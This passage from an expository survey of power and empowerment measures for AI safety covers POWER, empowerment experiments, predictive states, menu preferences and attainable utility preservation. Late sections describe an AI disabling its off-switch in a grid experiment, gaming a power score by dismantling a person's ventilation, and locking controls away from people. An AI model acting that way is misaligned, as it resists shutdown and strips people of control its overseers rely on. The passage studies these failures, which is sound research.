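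A commenter called Ofer raised a parallel objection to POWER in online discussions with Turner. Ofer imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The state graph is then a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same POWER. A student locked in a cupboard has as much POWER as one who is free to walk around, provided the blog keeps recording the same number of possible actions. Ofer added that a realistic model might contain such a record without anyone putting it there, because if the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the complete physical state preserves the history of the agent's actions, except where different actions have exactly the same effect.

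Turner came to reject his earlier view that the power-seeking theorems depended on subjective modelling choices. A trained agent receives its inputs in some encoding, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and sends its outputs in another, such as numbers that control motors. If its next input depends only on its present input and latest action, the two encodings and the task together determine the MDP. The claim that being caught by the red ghost is really an enormous number of different states is therefore a claim about the agent's encoding, and it is false for an ordinary Pac-Man player. Turner accepted that if it were true, most goals would favour getting caught immediately.

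Ofer replied with a more general version of the blog, a device that logs every action and affects nothing else. Ofer argued that adding it to a large and complicated world shouldn't change what most goals favour, but it makes POWER equal in every state. Turner agreed that POWER becomes equal, and thought this was the correct result for goals that can depend on the log, since such goals can reward any sequence of actions. The goals that people would give an agent mostly ignore the log. If two states that differ only in their logs always get the same reward, the original tendencies return. This is the same fix as giving two variants of an outcome the same utility, and it requires someone to know that the log doesn't matter.

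The two then disagreed about whether a log is special. Ofer compared it to a security camera recording, which is an ordinary part of the world. Turner answered that a destroyed robot can no longer affect a recording, whereas the imagined device would keep logging an agent's choices after the agent had been blown up. Ofer suggested considering instead a robot that is shut in a small box and can affect almost nothing, but still leaves traces of its actions. Ofer also wanted to give more weight to rewards with short descriptions. Turner doubted that this would help, because many simple rewards depend on the log. The exchange ended without agreement.

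Another commenter accepted that the interface determines the model, but said that choosing the interface was then subjective. Turner replied that what people will build is an empirical question, so a forecaster can assign probabilities to different architectures and work out the tendencies under each.

That reply is convincing if the aim is to predict what a particular machine will do. A robot whose camera can't resolve dust can't learn a preference among dust patterns from its images, but one with a sharper camera might. The reply is less convincing if the aim is to compare how much power two positions give. Fitting the sharper camera can raise the left door's measured power above the right door's, although both doors lead to the same results as before. The camera can distinguish a definite number of patterns, but the encoding doesn't settle whether being able to choose among them is a form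 of power.

### People have no engineered encoding

For a human principal, the factual part is also harder to establish, because nobody designed the interface. A person's observations could be the light that reaches their eyes, what they notice, or what they later remember. All three descriptions are true of the same person at once, so assigning probabilities to different architectures doesn't help to choose among the descriptions.

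The finest description makes the score almost useless. Nearly every movement, such as a turn of the head, produces a different image on the retina, so a prisoner looking around a cell can send a great deal of information from muscles to eyes. The prisoner therefore scores about as high as anyone else with the same range of movement. Counting memories as observations has a similar effect, because they work like Ofer's log and record much of what a person has just done.

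A psychologist could base the list of observations on evidence by testing which dust patterns a person can tell apart. A person with a trained eye might distinguish a thousand patterns and so score 9.97 bits behind the left door. But the test can't show that this person would give up all of those patterns for a choice between R1 and R2.

A machine that protected this kind of capacity could still take over everything the principal used to control, as long as it left them with a video game that responds differently to every button. The channel from their actions to their observations would have a high capacity, even though the game would be the only thing they influenced. A designer could prevent this by counting only observations of, say, the principal's bank account and front door, but that again means choosing which features matter.

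*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which analyses how an AI adviser can erode a person's control, compares empowerment and POWER as ways to measure this. Empowerment needs no distribution over rewards. It also doesn't count luck as control, whereas POWER can be high in a state that gives high reward whatever the person does. But a loss of empowerment doesn't show what the person can still achieve by their own standards, so the paper uses empowerment only as a check on its other results.

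### What the experiments of 2026 measured

Until recently, researchers mostly computed empowerment in small simulated worlds, where the choice of observations was easy to overlook. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train agents to seek empowerment in much larger worlds, including a survival game and two robot simulations.

Their definition replaces single actions with skills. A skill is a policy that reacts to what happens, labelled by a vector z, and the empowerment of a state s₀ is

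max over sets of skills of I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀).

The program chooses the future state S₊ by drawing a random delay, with longer delays less likely, and taking the state after that delay. This replaces a fixed horizon with a discount factor. The factor is 0.99 in the robot simulations, which gives an average delay of 100 steps, and 0.95 in the game, which gives an average of 20.

Computing the maximum exactly is impractical, so the program trains a classifier to predict which skill the agent was using, given the starting state and a later one. The better the classifier predicts, the more distinguishable futures the agent can produce, and under the paper's assumptions the classifier's average success gives a lower bound on empowerment. One policy learns to move to states where this estimate is high, and another carries out skills from there.

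The formula refers to the whole future state, but the classifier usually receives only some of its variables. Ji and colleagues restrict its input because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment by disturbing irrelevant things it can control. The policies still receive the full observation.

| Environment | What the classifier receives | Where the agent goes or what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot in an arena with a ball | All 42 variables | Walks to the middle of the arena |
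| AntSoccer, the same robot and arena | The ball's two coordinates | Walks to the ball, then kicks it in different directions |
| BuilderBench, a gripper with three blocks | The blocks' nine coordinates | Moves behind the blocks, then knocks them about |
| Craftax-Classic, a survival game | The 12 entries of the inventory | Gathers materials, makes tools and avoids enemies |

The two experiments with the ant show that the most powerful place depends on which variables count. It is where the ant has the most room to move when every variable counts, but next to the ball when only the ball counts. The body, the arena and the training method are the same in both experiments, but the starting positions differ somewhat, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

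In the survival game, each observation consists of 1,345 numbers. Ji and colleagues had the agent seek control over its inventory, partly because they didn't want it to seek control over its health, hunger and thirst, which could include learning to make its health worse. The agent consistently unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements without any reward from the game. The best earlier method for exploring without such rewards unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. Early in training, the agent also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. These results are strong evidence that seeking empowerment can produce useful behaviour in a complicated world, given a good choice of variables. However, an agent trained with a variant of the reward unlocked more than nine achievements, even though that variant no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment, so success in the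 game doesn't directly test the measure.

Restricting the variables wasn't enough in the robot simulations. Continuous positions can carry unlimited information, so a classifier could recognise skills from movements too small to matter. Ji and colleagues therefore add random noise to the classifier's inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the ant and 0.01 for the blocks. Even with the noise, one version of the method failed when it included all 42 of the ant's variables. The classifier and the policies came to rely on tiny disturbances, so the estimated information was high even though the ant did nothing of interest. These disturbances are an example of controllable dust, which the designers guard against by choosing the noise level and the list of variables.

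Theoretical work that starts from observations also tends to return to states for computation. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, take their definitions from Abel and Bowling's interface, but find directed information very hard to optimise directly in an MDP. They follow earlier work on empowerment and use a recursion that measures information between actions and neighbouring states. In their setting, an agent's maximum empowerment per step is log2|S|, so it depends on the number of listed states unless someone first rebuilds the states from observations. These systems are only partly observation-based in practice, since Lucas and Precup compute with a given list of states, and Ji and colleagues measure influence over variables they chose because control over them seemed worth having.

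## State spaces derived from observations or from choices

A state list would no longer be an arbitrary input if the evidence uniquely determined it. Computer scientists have tried to derive states from the observations an agent could make, and economists have derived something similar from people's choices between sets of options.

### States as predictions

In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) describe a system's state by predicting what one would observe after taking various actions. A test is a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions from which one can calculate the prediction for every other test.

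In one example, a system occupies one of five positions in a row. Floating moves it one place left or right at random, and resetting sends it to the right-hand end. The observer sees a 1 if the system is already at that end when it is reset, and a 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to show a 1. The chance drops to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and eventually approaches 0.2. No record of fixed length is enough to predict this, because the last reset may lie further back than the record goes. But two predictions, the chance of a 1 on resetting now and the chance after one more float, are always enough.

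Updating those two predictions takes a nonlinear rule. Littman and his co-authors prove that even if the rules have to be linear, the number of tests need not exceed the number of states in the smallest conventional model with hidden states. Splitting a hidden state into variants that behave alike doesn't require more tests, since every test has the same probability in each variant.

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, defines states using all possible tests at once. An instrumental state gives the probability of every observation after every sequence of actions and earlier observations. Two situations are the same instrumental state if all these probabilities match. Kosoy proves that if any differ, some policy would produce different observations in the two situations, at least statistically.

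Possible observations count here as well as actual ones. Suppose the person behind the right door chooses between R1 and R2 in the dark. Channel capacity at that moment is zero. But if the room has a light switch, R1 and R2 are different instrumental states, even if nobody touches the switch.

### The square

The simplest interesting case has two actions, two observations and one step. An example is a box with two buttons and a lamp, where the box stops working for good after one press. Let x be the probability that the first button lights the lamp, and y the probability that the second does. Each can be any number from 0 to 1, so the instrumental states form a square. Its corners are a dead box (0, 0), a working box (1, 1), and two boxes in which only one button works, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

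With only one button, the space would be a line segment, and every point on it would be a mixture of the two ends in exactly one way, whereas a point in the square can be a mixture of the corners in several ways. A person who gets either the dead box or the working box on a coin toss is at the centre of the square, because either button lights the lamp half the time. A person who gets one of the two half-working boxes on a coin toss is also at the centre, and neither person can find out which pair of boxes the toss was between.

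This puts a limit on rewards. Expected utility theory requires the reward for a lottery to be the average of the rewards for its results. Since the two lotteries are the same instrumental state, they must also have the same reward, so

R(0, 0) + R(1, 1) = R(1, 0) + R(0, 1).

More generally, every reward on the square has the form R(x, y) = a + bx + cy, which Kosoy calls affine. A reward of 1 for the half-working boxes and 0 for the other two is not affine. That reward depends on whether the two buttons fail together, which a single press can't show.

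If the person could press both buttons in turn, they could tell the two lotteries apart. The space has 2 dimensions for one step, 10 for two steps and 42 for three, and Kosoy's full version has no limit on the number of steps. The 2018 standard of counterfactual equivalence would distinguish the two lotteries even for an agent that acts only once.

### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy wanted to describe agents that care about things they don't see. A woman in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity may never observe the life she saves, but somebody could check whether it was saved. By contrast, an agent with two actions, one secretly good and the other secretly bad, that sees the same thing whatever it does could never learn from experience which action to prefer. Instrumental rewards include the first kind of concern but not the second.

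Kosoy's main theorem about these rewards makes the distinction exact. Every continuous affine reward equals the average score of some experiment that is certain to end. Conversely, every such experiment with bounded scores defines a continuous affine reward. On the square, the experimenter can toss a fair coin to decide which button to press. After the first button, the score is a + 2b if the lamp lights and a if it doesn't. After the second, it is a + 2c if the lamp lights and a if it doesn't. The average score is a + bx + cy, as required.

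The estimate applies to the state at the start of the experiment, and the experiment may destroy that state. Kosoy imagines an agent making paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look at the metal, but opening the shutter sets off the machinery and ruins the metal. The agent can learn how well its methods work by looking occasionally, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time.

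Some ordinary tasks need rewards outside this class. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) describes a robot that moves back and forth along a five-cell corridor, loading at one end and unloading at the other. Its observations depend on its position but not on whether it is carrying anything. The model has 10 hidden states, but five tests are enough to predict every observation. A loaded robot and an empty one in the same cell then have the same predictive state, so no function of that state can reward the robot for loading only when it is empty. Baisero and Amato regard this as a defect and extend the representation so that it also predicts rewards.

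The robot could still track its load by remembering which end it visited last. Kosoy defines a wider class of "semi-instrumental" rewards, which can depend on the agent's history as well as on the instrumental state, and these would cover the robot's task. But any policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward, which is the same problem that unrestricted utilities over policies had.

The formalism assumes that observations never stop, so death is harder to handle. The simplest fix is a special observation that the agent receives forever once it is dead. All deaths then share one instrumental state and one reward, so a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by stepping in front of a bullet would have no reason to care whether the client survived.

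Kosoy considers three solutions. The agent could continue as a "ghost" that observes the world without affecting it, but she calls this very fragile. The model could include many dead states with different rewards, but this would reintroduce unobservable rewards, and the guarantee that the agent can learn would be lost. The agent could also rely on an outside adviser to steer it through irreversible choices, including choices about its own destruction. Kosoy thinks this is the most promising solution, though she leaves the proof to future work. The adviser's judgement would then determine how much the world after the agent's death matters.

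### A power score on instrumental states

Kosoy doesn't propose a measure of power, but someone could build one modeled on POWER. They would work out which instrumental states a person can bring about, draw many affine rewards, and average the best the person could get under each. As with channel capacity, dust that the person could never detect wouldn't affect the score, but dust they could see would.

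The measurer would also need a distribution over rewards. The usual default gives every state an independent reward, which is impossible here because the rewards of any three corners of the square determine the fourth. Suppose the measurer draws three of the rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates the fourth. Ann can choose between the dead box and the working box, and Ben can choose between the two half-working boxes.

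| Corner whose reward the measurer calculates | Ann's average best reward | Ben's average best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Working box | 19/24 ≈ 0.79 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Either half-working box | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 19/24 ≈ 0.79 |

The calculated reward varies more than the others, which favours whoever has that box as an option. A distribution that treated all four corners alike would make Ann and Ben tie. But many distributions do that, and they can rank other pairs of positions differently.

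Kosoy raises a related problem of how to extend a reward from one model's states to all instrumental states. One suggestion is to favour rewards that a short computer program can specify, but program length depends on the programming language, and Kosoy leaves the question open. Once the interface is settled, observations therefore give the measurer a standard state space, but no standard distribution of rewards over it.

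Other researchers doubt that observations alone should determine states. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent that must construct its own states needs a principle besides maximising reward, and sketch one based on how closely the agent and its environment are coupled. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024), the states depend on the agent's goal, and refining the goal can give the agent states that are easier to control. A power score computed on those states could rise because the goal changed, even if the world stayed the same.

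### Tastes revealed by menus

Economists start instead from people's preferences. Someone who books a restaurant months ahead may not know whether they will want steak or salad, and so may prefer a menu with both to a menu with only one. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, treats such preferences as evidence of what the person thinks they might want.

His theorem needs three conditions. The person ranks all menus consistently. A menu is never worse than a part of it. And if adding certain dishes to a menu is worth nothing, adding them is still worth nothing after the menu has grown in some other way. There is then a set of possible future tastes such that the person ranks every menu x by

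V(x) = the sum, over tastes s, of the highest U(b, s) among the dishes b in x.

In Kreps's model, the person acts as if they will discover their taste before dinner and then order the best dish for it. The possible tastes serve as the states, and they are derived from the person's choices rather than listed at the start.

The same choices can fit very different sets of tastes. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows this with a person who prefers longer menus to shorter ones. The version below uses the results behind the two doors. The numbers are the utilities of each result under six tastes, which form two separate sets, A and B.

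| Result | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| R1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three results are worth 1, 2 and 3 under the tastes in set A, and 3, 5 and 6 under those in set B. Both sets rank every menu by how many results it contains, although they have no taste in common. A state space built from these choices would therefore be as arbitrary as one the measurer had written down.

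### Why lotteries help

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solve the problem by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose the menu consists of L and a coin toss between R1 and R2, and the person can add a coin toss between L and R2. With the tastes in set A, the addition is worthless and the total stays at 2, because the menu already has something at least as good for each taste. With set B, the total rises from 4.5 to 5, because under taste B3 the new toss is worth 1.5 and everything else on the menu is worth 1. An observer can therefore tell the two sets apart by whether the person would give anything up for the extra lottery.

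The axioms for a person who never minds a longer menu are as follows:

- The person ranks all menus consistently.
- Very small changes to the lotteries on two menus never overturn a strict preference between them.
- The person is not indifferent between all menus.
- Adding options never makes a menu worse.
- If menu x is better than menu y, it remains better after the person mixes each of them with a third menu z in the same proportions. An equal mixture of x and z contains every lottery that gives an even chance of some item from x and some item from z.

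The last axiom, independence, is the most demanding. Dekel and his co-authors defend it by comparing the mixture with a coin toss that decides which menu the person will get. They argue that a person who is sure their later choices will follow expected utility theory should find the mixture and the coin toss equally good.

Given these axioms, the person values each menu by taking the best expected utility it offers under each taste and adding these up with positive weights. The set of tastes is essentially unique if every taste obeys expected utility theory. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) found in a corrigendum to the paper that the original version for people who sometimes prefer shorter menus needed a stronger continuity axiom, but the version above holds.

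The proof of uniqueness is geometric. Under expected utility theory, each taste divides the lotteries into better and worse along a straight boundary. One can design a menu whose edges each lie along the boundary of a different taste. Extending the menu past one edge then adds an option that is preferred only under that edge's taste. If the person values no such extension, they don't have that taste. The tastes are unique because each one could be tested for separately with a large enough set of offers.

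### Why the probabilities remain hidden

Each weight combines how likely a taste is with how much it matters, so the weights are not simply the probabilities of having each taste. Suppose a diner thinks they are equally likely to want steak or salad, and getting the dish they want is worth 1 in either case. Another diner has a 0.9 chance of wanting steak, in which case getting it is worth 5/9, and a 0.1 chance of wanting salad, in which case getting it is worth 5. Both diners give each taste a weight of 0.5, because 0.9 × 5/9 and 0.1 × 5 both equal 0.5. They therefore rank every menu identically, including menus of lotteries.

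Economists usually find a person's probabilities by offering bets on a prize that is worth the same however the bet turns out. Here the person is uncertain what the prizes are worth, so none of them has a fixed value. Dekel and his co-authors suggest adding one that does, such as money. If a dollar is worth the same to the diner whatever they feel like eating, it provides a common scale for their possible tastes.

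Sadowski's *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009) uses outside information instead. In the published version, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the person chooses a menu for each piece of information they might receive, such as a weather forecast. The information can change how likely each taste is but not how much it matters. Suppose the person's choices reveal weights of 0.8 for steak and 0.8 for salad when the forecast is cold, and 0.5 and 2 when it is hot. Because the probabilities for each forecast must sum to 1, only one solution fits both forecasts. In that solution, getting salad matters four times as much as getting steak, and the chance of wanting steak is 80% when the forecast is cold and 50% when it is hot.

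A third method, from Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (2013), combines a person's ranking of menus with the frequencies of their later choices. It requires that any option that improves a menu is sometimes chosen, and that any option sometimes chosen, other than by breaking a tie, improves the menu. Under these conditions the probabilities and the utilities are both unique. The same data can show that someone failed to foresee a taste, as when a diner who saw no value in having salad on the menu later orders it.

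### A power score from menus

None of these papers tries to measure an agent's power, but the formula applies directly. An achievable set is a menu of lotteries over outcomes, and the formula scores it by the average of best(D, u), with weights and utility functions that now come from the person's own choices. The combined weights are enough to compute this score, without separate probabilities. A measurer who wanted to treat every taste as equally important would need the separate probabilities, because the two diners would then get different scores.

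This score handles the dust better than any measure based only on transitions or observations. Suppose the person has the three tastes in set A, equally weighted, and doesn't care about dust. The left door scores 1/3 and the right door 2/3. Adding dust to the list of outcomes doesn't change either score, whether the person or a draught sets the pattern, because the person values all the patterns equally under every taste. But if the person might need to signal to a guard, they will prefer a particular pattern under one of their tastes, and being able to make it will raise the score.

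The measurer still has to list the outcomes that the lotteries range over. If the list leaves out the dust, the person cannot show that it matters. Too much detail does not harm the score, so the measurer can err on the side of including more. But the person then has to compare menus of lotteries over thousands of outcomes that are almost all alike.

A more basic difficulty is that the score measures how good a position is for someone, which isn't quite the same as power. A person who is certain to want L gains nothing from having R1 and R2 available as well. A prisoner who is certain never to want to leave would score the same whether the cell door was locked or open. One could try to isolate the value of flexibility by subtracting the value of the best single option. For the diner with two equally weighted tastes, a menu of steak and salad is worth 1 and either dish alone is worth 0.5,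 so flexibility is worth 0.5. But if the restaurant adds a third dish that completely satisfies both tastes, the difference falls to 0, although the diner has lost nothing.

The method also requires stable preferences. If something persuaded the prisoner to stop wanting to leave, the score would no longer include the loss. Comparing people requires a further assumption about the scale of their utilities, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices.

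Many people also violate the axiom that a longer menu is never worse. Someone on a diet, for example, may prefer a menu without dessert. Dekel and his co-authors allow for this by giving negative weights to tastes the person would rather not be able to satisfy. A power score with negative weights could fall when the person gained an option, and the measurer would have to decide whether to accept that or overrule the person's choices.

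If the principal is a group, it may have no consistent ranking. Suppose that B1, B2 and B3 are the tastes of three committee members instead of three possible tastes of one person. Two members prefer L to R1, two prefer R1 to R2, and two prefer R2 to L. Majority preferences then form a cycle even among menus with a single item, so the theorem doesn't apply.

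## Power over the features an overseer cares about

A person's choices between menus can show that they don't care about dust, but only after they have compared a great many menus. An overseer, someone responsible for checking how an AI affects people, could instead name the properties of the world that matter, or have a program infer them. A person's power is then their ability to control those properties.

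### Impact on people and changes to the world

The case for this approach grew out of research on side effects, which at first treated harmful actions as those that greatly change the state of the world. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), argued that an event has an impact on people when it changes how well they can achieve their goals. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously without affecting anyone, while losing one's keys changes very little physically but can disrupt someone's day.

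Turner also argued that impact doesn't depend on ontology, meaning the set of things a person thinks the world is made of. Someone who receives a $20,000 bonus would find it just as important if they had never heard of atoms. People sometimes lose their sense of what matters when their view of the world changes, for example after concluding that only particles exist and that love therefore can't. Turner thinks this happens because they have become unsure whether anything is worth attaining. A description of the world can't merge everything into a single state, he says, but any description that can represent what a person cares about will do.

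Ricardo Meneghin, a commenter, doubted that a real agent would treat the rearranged stars as a large change. He argued that a useful agent ignores the air it displaces, and that its representation of the world will give people a lot of weight if they could affect its plans. That representation would then provide a good impact measure without extra work. However, a representation that suits the agent's task can leave out things that matter only to people, as when a robot that doesn't breathe has little reason to keep track of fresh air.

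### From features to a score

Let φ be a function that takes an outcome and returns the values of certain features, such as the colour of a wall. To measure power over those features, one applies φ to every outcome and computes capacity or the average best utility on the results. Outcomes with the same feature values count as one, so extra dust does not change the measured power.

The function that merged worlds in a Cartesian frame had the same effect, but it is easier to specify when outcomes are described by separate features. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, but the overseer only has to decide whether each of the twenty features matters.

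Ideally, φ would separate two outcomes exactly when the overseer values them differently. Participants in forum discussions of Turner's work concluded that attainable utility and reachability would then be equally robust to finer descriptions, as long as nobody draws new random goals from the longer list of outcomes or treats each variant of an outcome as a separate target.

### Asking which features matter

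People rarely think of every relevant feature in advance. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a robot that starts with incomplete permissions and asks about the rest. The paper describes a house by features such as the state of each door, box and carpet. The robot knows that it may change some features and must leave others alone. It treats any feature it is unsure about as forbidden and looks for the best plan that changes none of the forbidden features.

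Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the robot first works out which answers could change its plan. Suppose it has to turn off a switch in another room. The fastest route would dirty a clean carpet, and the other routes require opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. No good route disturbs a third box, so the robot never asks about it.

If the robot can ask only one question, about at most k features, it chooses the question by minimax regret. For each possible question, it finds the case in which a different question would have helped more by the widest margin. It then asks the question for which that margin is smallest.

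The method was tested in 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, each a separate feature. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and took less time than that search as k grew. A simpler heuristic, which built the question greedily, did nearly as well when k was small but often did worse at intermediate values. The trials used a simulated user and a list of features supplied by the programmers. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a sequel by the same researchers, covers robots that have no safe plan at first. These robots ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

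This kind of permission protects a feature's value but not a person's control over it. A robot forbidden to change the colour of a wall could still throw away the paint. To prevent that, the list would need another feature for whether the person can repaint the wall.

Current lists are much longer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), an expert-guided platform for evaluating how AI systems affect people, has 809 metrics in psychological, physical and social domains. Its designers say the domains are not exhaustive and may overlap, so an overseer who added up such metrics could miss one loss and count another twice.

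People's choices can also show how much weight to give each feature. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people chose between plans for dealing with harm after an AI agent's mistake. They preferred fast, focused plans and tended to reject comprehensive ones. A plan's side harms had no significant effect on their choices, though few overseers would want to drop side harms from the list of features on this evidence. The weights also varied with the situation, so weights estimated from one kind of incident might be wrong for another.

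### Inferring features from what people have left behind

The way people arrange their surroundings reveals some of their preferences. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) presents an algorithm based on this observation.

The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the room for some time before the robot arrived. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and she usually but not always takes the best action. For any set of weights, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the paths by which Alice could have produced the room as the robot finds it. It looks for the weights that make this total highest, with a mild preference for small weights, and combines them with the robot's assigned task.

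As a simplified example, suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, each time by one of four equally quick routes, one of which would have broken the vase. If she didn't care about the vase and chose at random, it would have survived with probability (3/4)^5, or about 0.24. If she did care, it would certainly have survived. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should now be about 81% confident that she cares. But if none of the routes went near the vase, its survival would not be evidence that she cares, because it would have survived either way.

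The experiments followed this pattern:

| Test | Stated task only | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Supply a train with batteries without instructions | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
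| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

In the battery test, one battery was missing and the train was running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice was willing to use up batteries to keep the train running. The reachability penalty counted a used battery as damage. In the last test, the robot did avoid the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have broken the vase.

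Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and gave the robot a correct model of how the room works. Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned models in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), and their program could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state. But we can infer little from the result of someone's choice about which other options they want to have. For example, a blue wall is evidence that Alice likes blue, but not that she wants to keep the option of red.

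### Learning features from behaviour

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) use a program to learn which differences to track. Their robot tries to increase a person's effective empowerment, which is the information that the person's current action carries about a randomly chosen later state. Unlike ordinary empowerment, which covers every way the person could act, effective empowerment depends on how they actually act.

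The program learns numerical summaries of present situations and future states. Training makes each situation's summary similar to the summary of the future that followed and unlike the summaries of other futures. One version of the situation's summary includes the person's action and another leaves it out. If including the action makes the right future easier to pick out, the person has influence, and the robot receives the difference as its reward.

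In *Overcooked*, a two-player cooking game, this robot and a simulated person scored 91.3 in a cramped kitchen. A robot that moved at random scored 69.3, and one using an earlier approximation of empowerment scored 5.1. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. Myers and colleagues also prove that, given enough patience, the person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of their effective empowerment. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over the state list, so if the list includes a thousand patterns of dust, most of those rewards will be largely about dust.

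*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, with the program's text as the state. A language model estimates how predictable each stretch of existing code is. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch that stays above a chosen level of predictability and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. With simulated programmers, success rates on difficult problems were on average 192% higher than with a conventionally fine-tuned assistant.

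These results are good evidence that the method makes a helpful assistant. The method is less convincing as a way to identify what matters, because a choice can be unpredictable without being important. For example, an arbitrary variable name can be harder to predict than a choice between two algorithms.

### A feature missing from the list

Suppose a person can paint a wall red or blue and can independently turn a room's ventilation on or off. An AI then takes away their control of the ventilation but not of the wall's color.

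| Features on the list | Power before | Power after | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |
| Colour and ventilation | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If colour is the only feature on the list, the score doesn't change. If the AI also buys two more colours of paint, the score rises to 2 bits, so an AI rewarded for this score would dismantle the ventilation to build a paint mixer.

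Each source of features can miss the ventilation. A robot that asks questions treats unknown features as forbidden only if they are on its list. Inference from the state of the room fails if the fan has always run automatically, because the air would have been fresh whatever the person wanted. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm would similarly fail to infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, since human action didn't put it there. Effective empowerment undervalues controls that people seldom use. If the person changes the ventilation only one time in a hundred, the control contributes about 0.08 bits, even though they could use it at any time.

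A list can also leave out people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that learns to increase one user's effective empowerment by moving boxes around a grid that the user shares with a bystander. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues point out that a measure based on reachable states can miss this loss, because a state may stay reachable only through somebody else's actions. If the AI locks the ventilation with a code that only it has, every setting is still possible, but the person can no longer choose one.

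### Whether an impact measure can be neutral about values

A measure that could protect people without a list of what they care about would avoid the problem of omissions. Critics doubt that this is possible because a measure that treats all physical differences alike will mostly track molecules, as in Filan's example of the air in a room. Limiting what the AI can perceive would remove some of this detail, but poisonous gas is also hard to perceive. On this view, nobody can filter out the irrelevant differences without knowing something about which ones are relevant.

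The main counterexample is attainable utility preservation, the penalty that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the AI doesn't pursue but must remain about equally able to achieve. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

the sum, over auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the best total reward for goal i that the AI could obtain after acting, or after doing nothing for one step. The AI subtracts a scaled version of this sum from its reward for the task. Gains count as well as losses, because otherwise an AI could avoid being switched off without any penalty.

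Each auxiliary goal in the experiments assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The experiments used 30 goals by default, although five were enough to prevent side effects. The goal the designers wanted didn't have to be among them. In small grids, the robot avoided jamming a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The version that learned without a model of its environment failed one of the five tests by disabling its off-switch, because a one-step comparison gives too little weight to delayed effects.

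These grids contained only a few objects, so even random goals were about crates and people. Suppose instead that a robot can leave a crate in either of two places and the floor in any of m dust patterns, and that each random goal rewards only the final result. The robot then has 2m possible results. Jamming the crate reduces that number to m, and switching the robot off reduces it to one.

| Event | Average loss, m = 1 | Average loss, m = 1,000 |
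|---|---|---|
| The crate jams | 0.167 | 0.0005 |
| Someone switches the robot off | 0.167 | 0.4995 |

With a thousand dust patterns, jamming the crate barely changes the measured power, and losing half the patterns would change it by exactly the same amount. But the random goals still register a large change in the robot's own power, provided that being switched off counts as a single result. This supports Turner's view that the auxiliary goals needn't resemble human values, because almost any goal becomes harder to achieve when an agent loses most of its power. The crate result also supports the critics, since jamming the crate is the kind of side effect the penalty was meant to prevent.

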